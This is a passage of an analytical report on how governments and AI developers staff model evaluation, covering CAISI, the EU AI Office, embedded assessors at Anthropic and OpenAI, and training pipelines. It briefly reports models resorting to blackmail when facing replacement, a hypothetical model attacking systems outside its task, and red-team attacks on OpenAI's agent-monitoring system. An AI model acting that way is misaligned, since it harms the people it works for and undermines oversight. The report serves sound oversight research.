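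It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, a former Anthropic researcher took the job and lost it within days. The Associated Press says the administration fired him, while the Wall Street Journal says the White House abruptly asked him to resign (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished in Hindustan Times). Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

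The next search may be harder as a result. Many of the people who know enough to run the centre have worked for a leading developer. They now have to consider whether a dispute between the White House and a former employer could end their appointment.

Later in 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The centre kept evaluating models privately. The White House also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. By August, Congress was asking why the public reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has called for the centre to get more money and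 responsibility.

The halt could also make it harder for the centre to recruit. The UK institute lists the chance to publish among the benefits of working there, because researchers rely on published work to show what they can do. An evaluator who spends two years at CAISSI writing reports that nobody outside government can read may find it harder to get her next job.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both are possible, but the critics have more evidence. The White House had already removed a director and an announcement, and its officials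 had stopped the public reports, while the extra money is still only hoped for.

The White House could help with recruitment. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI, includes Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. He is well placed to help CAISSI get exceptions to federal hiring rules. So far, Trump has described the Force's job in terms of American leadership and dealings with companies and the public.

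### Can a vendor take the place of a government team?

In February 2025, the US institute made an agreement with the data vendor Scale AI that offered a way to test models without hiring more government evaluators. The two would develop testing criteria together, and developers could volunteer their models for Scale to test, then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale argued that governments would otherwise need a lot of time and money to build their own testing capacity, and would probably never keep up with demand.

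A vendor can save a government some work and may be good value for routine tests with clear scoring. It can hire without a civil-service competition, set its own salaries and spread the cost of its software over many customers. But the government still needs people who can choose the criteria, recognise a badly designed test and decide what a result means for national security. If those people leave, the government has to rely on the vendor's judgement.

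A vendor's circumstances can also change quickly. Meta invested in Scale four months after the agreement, so a firm partly owned by Meta was offering to test the models of Meta's competitors. The agreement appears to have produced no published assessment, so there is no way to check whether it saved the government anything.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, has asked what role government testing has if developers are also encouraged to set up their own evaluation teams or hire outside ones. One answer is that developers can limit what independent firms see or stop using them, while a government tester doesn't depend on developers for its income. But testing at CAISI is voluntary, so its evaluators also rely on developers for access.

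### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. EU staff rules give it four main ways to employ people:

- Officials have permanent posts, usually after an EU-wide competition.
- Temporary agents fill fixed-term posts, often senior or specialised ones.
- Contract agents also have fixed terms. The office advertised for technology specialists on this basis in 2024.
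- Seconded national experts work for the Commission while their own governments go on paying their salaries.

The European Commission can recruit contract agents faster than officials, but most can stay for no more than six years. That is longer than Microsoft let its temps stay, but a manager who wants to keep a good evaluator still eventually has to find her a different kind of post. Staff also generally have to be EU citizens, which rules out many people in London and San Francisco, where much of the field works. Pay depends on grade and experience, and the Commission has no equivalent of the UK's technical allowance.

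The office buys some of the expertise it can't easily hire. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. Five of the six parts covered particular risks, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. A contractor can develop these tests with staff who aren't subject to six-year limits or EU pay scales.

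The AI Act also requires a scientific panel of independent experts. A Commission regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the office on methods and on which models should face the strictest rules, and can warn it about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, but they don't serve as a testing team. Members must be independent of AI providers, which rules out people who currently work at the leading developers.

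The office probably needs its own evaluators more than CAISSI does, because it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A provider facing such a fine would look for every weakness in the evidence. Even if the contractor could explain how it ran the test, the Commission's staff would have to justify relying on the results.

### Calling in experts for an emergency

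Governments could also keep a fairly small permanent team and bring in more people during a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has proposed doing this with a reserve corps, pre-arranged contracts and wider hiring powers. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for such arrangements. The US government could not afford hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries, and its pay ceilings would probably rule out those salaries anyway. The most up-to-date experts mostly work elsewhere. Threats also change, and permanent hiring is slow.

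A reserve corps would consist of people with other jobs who had agreed to work for the government when called. Officials would vet and train them beforehand. Suppose the UK had 60 reservists who each trained for ten days a year at £660 a day. They would cost £396,000 a year, compared with £8.7 million for 60 full-time employees at the institute's top salary.

But the government could not count on all 60 experts. If a third couldn't leave their jobs at short notice, and half of the others worked for AI developers with a stake in the result, only 20 would be left. The experts most familiar with current models are also the most likely to have such a conflict of interest.

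Reservists' employers may also need them at the same time as the government does. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In an emergency like that, a bank or a software company would want its security specialists working on its own systems. A reserve would be more dependable if it drew heavily on universities, recent retirees and former government evaluators.

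Pre-arranged contracts would settle prices, confidentiality and access to models, so that officials could order work within days. They would suit tasks that a vendor's staff already do well, such as running a large set of hacking tests. But the vendor may also work for the developers, who will also want its help during a crisis. A government should therefore sign with several vendors and make each disclose its other clients.

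The evidence is strongest for wider hiring powers, because the UK has already used class approvals. A government could agree the roles and assessments in advance, then appoint people as soon as it needed them. The UK's experience also shows that such powers don't shorten the years of residence that security clearance requires or raise a pay ceiling.

Any of these schemes would need permanent staff to choose the reservists, keep the test environments working and give newcomers useful tasks on their first day. Reservists would also have arrived too late to help with the UK institute's own incident in July 2026, which its staff contained within about an hour of noticing it. Surge capacity looks most useful as an addition to a team like the UK's, and least useful as a substitute for one in the US, where CAISSI may have too few people to supervise a large group of newcomers.

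### Have governments converted their own contractors?

There is no documented case of a government turning contracted AI evaluators into permanent technical staff, so nobody knows what it would cost or how well it would work. Some evaluators have probably made the move individually. For example, the UK institute's consultants can apply for its advertised jobs, but the institute doesn't publish how many do.

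The US Defense Department tried something similar on a much larger scale, though not with AI evaluators. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced plans to replace contractors by hiring up to 13,000 civil servants in the following financial year and up to 30,000 over five years. In August 2010, he said the department wasn't saving as much as it had hoped, and he stopped creating most such posts in his own office, the defence agencies and the military's main commands. The plan replaced contractors' positions but did not promise jobs to the people who held them.

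His experience is a reason not to justify an in-house evaluation team mainly by its savings. A government would have a better reason to hire its contractors if it needed people who could see classified information and stay long enough to train others. It would also have to start vetting them well before their contracts ran out.

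## Can evaluators who work inside a company stay independent?

A contracted reviewer who joins a developer, unlike a government evaluator, works for the company whose model she tests. The developer then decides her pay, her promotion and what she may publish. But she can also read internal messages, ask an engineer why a result looks odd, and object before a release instead of after it. An outsider can criticise the developer in public without risking her salary, but she sees only what the developer agrees to show her, and it can decline to invite her back.

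*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. Evaluators also need to be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep working over time. The paper distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, data, money and models needed to test it. In the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who could only decide what to test were at most partly independent. A team inside Anthropic has little in common with those projects, but it has the same weakness because the company controls the systems the team works on.

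AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, has the narrower purpose of helping people check whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods. A tester could meet those conditions and still soften her report in the hope of being invited back. Adan and colleagues call this pressure structural capture, a term they take from the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker. It can shape a report without anyone censoring it. An employee feels the same pressure, and her whole income depends on the company.

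### METR's team at Anthropic

Embedded assessors are meant to see what a company's employees see while working for a different employer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (trying to make models behave as people intend).

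METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

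METR is so far the only organisation at the top level of a three-level system of access and publishing rights. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without permission. Organisations at the bottom level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results.

Assessors also differ in how they are funded. METR takes no payment for assessing risk, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which model use is sold. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the staff it is embedding from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,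 told CNBC that an auditor also has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will cost it future business. This concern applies more strongly to Accenture, a consulting firm, than to METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, though METR would also find it hard to do its work if developers stopped giving it access.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR had nearly finished another investigation at Anthropic when the company announced the embedded team. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic had much wider rights to redact this study than the embedded team's work.

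The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

METR concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person working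 faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Inside access changed the estimate of acceleration less than might be expected. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR added newer, unreleased models to the same company index and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The larger benefit was that someone outside Anthropic had checked the claim. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they are unlikely to have found it merely because they were looking for it.

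METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only disclose the removals and identify which conclusions relied on the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gives two reasons for them: the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could help other developers go faster. The second is a genuine safety concern. But both reasons justify removing much the same material, and readers can't tell which one led to any particular cut. Anthropic was also preparing to sell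 shares to the public that month, which gave it an unusually large financial interest in how the report read.

Even so, METR could publish criticism. Alongside the study, it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access in August, and more again in October. An employee with the same objections might have persuaded her colleagues to correct the report before it came out, but she probably couldn't have published her objections herself.

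This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one company and its best-known assessor. Anthropic would attract a lot of attention if it shut METR out, and a smaller organisation might not have that protection. It is unclear whether the narrower redaction rules of October would have kept in the evidence that Anthropic removed in November, because a company could interpret "model architecture details" broadly.

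### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi quotes the terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's own posts:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence that training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, that tests can draw out such behaviour, or that models have attempted it during internal use. They will also check whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice, and they will publish two reports.
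- METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and will look for failures that the company's own tests missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on the two agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
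- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than to an independent assessor's, because its job is to help OpenAI fix its models. Thezvi says the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

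METR takes no fee for this work, and it is unclear whether the other three accepted OpenAI's usual offer of payment.

Apollo has described its rules in the most detail. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

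This last rule is defensible because an engineer's remark over lunch may be wrong. But the rule gives OpenAI the most influence over the information it is least likely to have written down. If Apollo reports a refusal, readers will know that an employee told Apollo something important, but not what it was.

### Is this employee-like access?

In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The November terms fall well short. Employees can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and talk to any colleague they like, but the assessors can't read Slack and Apollo may interview only people OpenAI selects. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be informed before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.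 This would especially discourage employees with serious complaints about their managers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

Critics also object to the choice of topics. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and said assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than this proposal. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final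 say over so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions the article describes come from published terms.

OpenAI says the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

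This is a fair defence of a pilot. Four competent organisations will see things no outsider has seen before, and METR can pursue any evidence it finds within its one training run. But the defence doesn't address the complaint about Altman's promise, because he made that promise without waiting for industry standards. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what he described than OpenAI's are.

Evaluators with narrower access may still do good work. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A closely defined task suits that kind of test much better than it suits an open-ended search for undisclosed problems, because the company has to know where to direct the assessors.

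### The three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

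Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. It announced the four agreements about a month later. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had said, nobody had a good answer.

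No independent account exists of what the three shared or with whom, so it is impossible to say who is right. They may have broken a reasonable rule, such as a ban on sending certain files outside the company, or the company may have used a broad rule against people whose openness had become inconvenient. The public statements fit either explanation, since information shared with an assessor can also be sensitive company information.

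The effect on other employees may be similar in either case. Someone who sees a colleague lose his job after working closely with outside evaluators will probably say less to the next evaluator, unless she knows exactly what she may share. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives that certainty only to the people on it.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both kinds of assessor sit near the people they question and see a lot of confidential material, but the bank examiners' pay and powers are very different.

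In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and employs the examiners. Most of its money comes from fees it charges the banks, but a bank can't withhold an examiner's salary because it dislikes her report. A bank can sometimes switch regulators by changing the type of licence it holds, which critics have long seen as a weakness. Like a bank with its examiners, Anthropic can't cut METR's pay, but it could stop paying Accenture.

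Regulators also try to stop examiners from becoming too close to a bank. The OCC generally moves the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. No law imposes anything similar on embedded assessors. METR could rotate its staff voluntarily, but each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. The field is also small, so many assessors are likely to take their next job at a developer.

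The biggest difference between a bank examiner and METR is power. An examiner can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If she finds something dangerous, her agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR gets its access through an agreement and can't order Anthropic to do anything. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what he says were dozens of other losses of control. Unlike OpenAI's four assessors, he can ask a court to make the company hand over documents.

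METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its conclusions, while their reports are confidential. It has no power to give orders, so most of its influence comes from publicity.

The team's size is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Its three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's team will have far longer, at 24 person-months, but it has four large questions to answer.

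Even government examiners with all these powers can become too deferential. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University wrote a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. He found that supervisors were reluctant to challenge the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. A few years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed for refusing to change a critical finding, and the New York Fed said it was for her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding which account was true. Segarra worked for a regulator, so having a separate employer isn't enough to guarantee that an assessor can say what she thinks.

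### What a converted contractor would need

A contracted reviewer who becomes an employee does not have METR's distance from the developer. She may also be less willing to object than most of her new colleagues, because until recently her job was to follow instructions and a vendor could drop her without notice. The training she needs would be of limited use if an honest negative report ended her career at the company.

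An evaluator's manager should not be the person responsible for releasing the model on time. Companies face a similar problem in internal audit, where the head of the team usually reports to a committee of the board as well as to an executive. A developer could have the head of its evaluation team do the same, and have the committee approve decisions about that person's pay or dismissal. This gives only limited protection, since directors often own shares and want the release too. A fixed-term contract would also weaken the evaluator's position, because the developer could respond to an awkward finding by letting the contract run out without giving a reason.

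Contractors who become employees could gain legal protection when they report safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers employees, so freelancers and vendors' workers would need another source of protection.

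But the law doesn't list outside assessors among the people an employee may safely tell, which is the situation Balesni and Korbak say they were in. A developer could fill this gap by stating in writing which records any evaluator may show an embedded assessor without asking, and by promising not to discipline anyone for doing so. Anthropic's encouragement to talk freely to METR is a start, but a written rule would protect employees better.

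The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with an official position on safety. The opinion goes to a review panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, and the employee can appeal. An AI developer could adopt a simpler version. Suppose a new evaluator finds that a model attacked systems outside its task in three of 200 runs, but the draft system card calls its behaviour "consistently within scope". She would write a page explaining why she disagrees. Whoever approves the release would have to read it and reply in writing, and the company could not take away her bonus for writing it.

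The developer should also let its embedded assessors read these pages. The assessors would learn where the company's own experts disagree without having to find every problem themselves. The evaluator wouldn't have to choose between staying silent and leaking. The developer's lawyers may resist, because a court could later order the company to produce the file.

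## Where are new evaluators trained, and how long does it take?

There is no standard training for AI evaluators. They come from doctoral research, software and security jobs, fellowships and short courses, and most probably learn much of the work on the job.

### Research, software and security

A doctorate usually takes three or four years in the UK and five or more in the US. It can be in a field other than AI, because an epidemiologist, for example, already knows how to design a study, estimate uncertainty and defend a conclusion. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a short course in London that takes many people with this kind of background. Twelve of the 26 who finished in June 2026 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and the group included specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

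Software engineers can often build or repair a test environment from their first week, but they may never have had to interpret a score. ARENA's earlier groups leaned towards mid-career engineers, but in the June group only four people had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year.

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI developers' vacancies on one specialist job board listed information security skills. Yet she found very few programmes that prepare people for AI security. A developer that wants someone to run hacking tests will probably have to hire from ordinary security jobs and provide the AI training in-house.

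On-the-job training is hard to measure. Evaluation organisations don't appear to publish how long new employees work before others rely on their conclusions. Physicists and engineers still need supervised practice, as former raters do, but in different skills.

### What the programmes teach

Three of the better-known programmes are MATS, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None of them trains only evaluators.

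| Programme | Length | Intake | Acceptance rate | Time spent on evaluation | Where people go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | 126 offers for summer 2026 | 5.7% | Depends on the mentor | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | 26 finished in June 2026 | 5% or 6% | One week | 6 of the 26 had jobs, all agreed before the course |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | 10 to 15 places planned for the first group | No public figure | Depends on the project | Over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic |

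MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher. Its mentors come from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and from evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. In summer 2026, fellows got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS has trained 446 people in four years and is moving from two groups a year to three.

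MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside the organisation's main website, covers 2,203 applications for that summer. A language model screened out the weakest, which left 1,991. Of these, 804 scored well enough to apply to individual mentors, 189 made it onto at least one mentor's ranked list, and 126 got offers. Applicants could choose from five tracks, none named after evaluation. Mentors who work on capability tests recruit through the largest track, which is for experimental research.

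A rejection from MATS is weak evidence of whether someone could do the work. MATS (2026) compared application data with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. Results on a coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with the ratings. Application data as a whole explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the group. These relationships are weak partly because the comparison covers only people who were admitted, so the weakest applicants are missing.

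Alumni seem to value the programme for more than its teaching. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and successful alumni were more likely to do so. The survey's employment figures are inconsistent. A table shows at least 83% of each recent group working at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more.

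ARENA is a taught course that begins with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on how models work internally, reinforcement learning and evaluation, and a final week on a project. In the evaluation week, they practise modelling a threat, generating test questions, building AI agents and using Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. Their average confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1 out of 10.

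These are participants' own ratings, so they don't show whether anyone's evaluations improved. Participants also estimated that they could have learned the week's content alone in 1.3 weeks, their shortest estimate for any part of the course. Some wanted more help with telling a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance. A week therefore seems long enough to learn the tools, but learning when to trust a result seems to take longer.

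ARENA received 571 applications for the June course. Its report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 successful applicants in another, so the acceptance rate could be 5% or 6%. When the course ended, six more people were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications had come about through the course.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays engineers and researchers to work on a safety question with a mentor. Anthropic says that more than 40% of the first group later joined the company full-time. The first announcement offered 10 to 15 places, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, so that is probably five to seven people. Anthropic's list of research areas for 2026 includes AI security and ways to control untrustworthy models. The list doesn't name evaluation, but fellows do some of it. One project, described by Anthropic, found that models from several companies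 resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement.

Evaluation teams also hire from other programmes. LASR Labs, a London research fellowship, says 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, including some at the UK institute, at Apollo and on OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities. ARENA says its former participants work as engineers at organisations including the UK institute, Apollo and METR. Neither programme says how many people went to each organisation.

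A person can complete more than one programme, but the waits add up. Suppose an engineer applied to ARENA when applications opened on 24 February 2026, then applied to MATS during the course and got into its autumn group. She would finish on 4 December, more than nine months after first applying, with 15 weeks of training. She would also have had to get into two programmes that each accept roughly one in twenty applicants.

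### How many people graduate each year?

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, and says many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates come from her own research, which was unpublished when she wrote in spring 2026. She doesn't explain how she estimated the number of graduates. Her total excludes governance fellowships, which she guesses produce several hundred more people a year.

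The estimate is hard to reconcile with the size of the best-known programmes. Three MATS groups of about 120 would total about 360 people, and ARENA's June group and the 29 participants it reports for January and February bring that to about 415. Most of the other graduates would have to come from smaller fellowships and from large part-time ones such as SPAR, which runs remotely and has accepted about 300 people in a single round. A part-time project can be good preparation, but it differs from three months of full-time work with a mentor.

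MATS and ARENA both accept about 6% of applicants, rather than 3%. If every programme accepted 3%, 2,000 places would require about 67,000 applications. That is possible because people apply to several programmes at once, which also makes a low acceptance rate a poor measure of how many suitable people the field turns away.

Some people also graduate from more than one program. Eight of the 26 people in ARENA's June group came from AI safety work or another fellowship, so counting graduates overstates the number of new people by an unknown amount.

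Only a minority of graduates train as evaluators. When MATS recruited mentors for winter 2024–25, 14 of the applicants, or 16%, worked on evaluation. If the same share of this year's graduates did evaluation projects, that would be 320 to 400 people. This estimate is barely more than a guess, because it applies one programme's mentor applications from two years ago to the whole field. Graduates may also move into or out of evaluation when they take a job.

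It is also unclear how many graduates stay in the field. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles to trace over 600 former fellows. AI tools extracted the data, and a person then judged whether each fellow worked in AI safety. Zurek takes the result to be around 80%, but treats it with caution because people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn have probably done better than those who don't.

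### Why experienced people struggle to get in

Most fellows are early in their careers, although organisations often say they need senior people. Researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, along with seven leaders and recruiters already in the field. The professionals came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields, and had worked for 15 years on average. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move.

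Several candidates described very slow hiring. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who hadn't seen the earlier work. Tests that required several days in person were difficult for people who lived far away or had a job. Many candidates never learned why they had failed.

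Candidates also struggled to show they were qualified. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended or which vocabulary they used. Three organisations had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One was told to "build something" to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

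Employers had reasons to be careful. One received 670 applications for a single post. Some candidates submitted CVs that closely matched the advert but turned out to be false, and others with impressive backgrounds did poorly in work trials. But when an organisation leaves a post empty for months, nobody does the work.

Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Many wanted jobs in operations or policy, but the findings about slow hiring and unfamiliar CVs probably apply to evaluators too, since much of an evaluator's knowledge can come from another profession. A bank auditor or a hospital statistician would recognise a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, even if she had never attended an AI safety event.

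### Looking for talent in consultancies

Another possible source is IT consultancies, which employ millions of people. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many of them could do technical research on AI, meaning they could train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and work out why a model was misbehaving.

In summer 2025, researchers looked for suitable firms through personal contacts, web searches, a business database, and the affiliations on research papers and at major conferences. They left out firms with fewer than ten employees or less than two years' history. Of the 2,121 firms they screened, they kept 403 that appeared to offer machine learning consulting. Those firms had 3,269,000 employees in total.

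They then estimated each firm's number of researchers from LinkedIn profiles:

1. Two people read 585 CVs and decided whether each person fitted the definition. They accepted 153.
2. The team checked keyword searches and language models against those decisions, and chose the three best searches and three models.
3. A statistical model combined the six results to estimate the probability that each employee was a researcher. It allowed for the chance that several methods would make the same mistake.
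4. For firms where the team had only keyword counts, it generated artificial employee records to match the counts. It halved the resulting estimates after comparing them with firms for which it had real records.

The central estimate was 1,121 researchers, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. 81 firms accounted for about 79% of the total, and the method found no researchers at 126 others.

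The interval is wide because such a rare group is very difficult to find. On the test CVs, the combined method correctly identified 79% of the researchers and wrongly accepted about 7% of everyone else. Used as a simple filter on all 3.27 million employees, it would wrongly accept roughly 240,000 people, more than 200 times the number of actual researchers. The team therefore assumed in advance how common researchers were, from 10% of staff at firms with under 100 employees to 0.1% at the largest. The final number depends heavily on these assumptions.

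A check on AI companies suggests the method can also miss people. It found nine researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues attribute to having only keyword counts for Anthropic and using assumptions meant for consultancies. But language models did read the CVs of OpenAI's staff, and the estimate there was still only 96 out of 6,500.

The team also tested some firms directly. It contacted 97, more than half of which were not on the list of 403. Twenty applied and eight did a paid trial, in which two people had three days to program a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results, giving the most weight to whether the code was correct, then to whether the experiment was rigorous and repeatable.

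Three firms scored over 90% and got a recommendation, two got a conditional one, and three got none. The firms charged $45 to $350 an hour, although two did the trial for free. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30% to 40% on the same task. Those models are from 2025, so the result is no longer a good guide to what AI can do.

The trial is better evidence than the headcount because it shows that some consultancies can do difficult machine-learning work to a high standard. But only eight firms took part, and they chose to apply, so they can't represent all 403. The success rate of five in eight is also for firms, not individual employees.

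### Could consultants retrain as evaluators?

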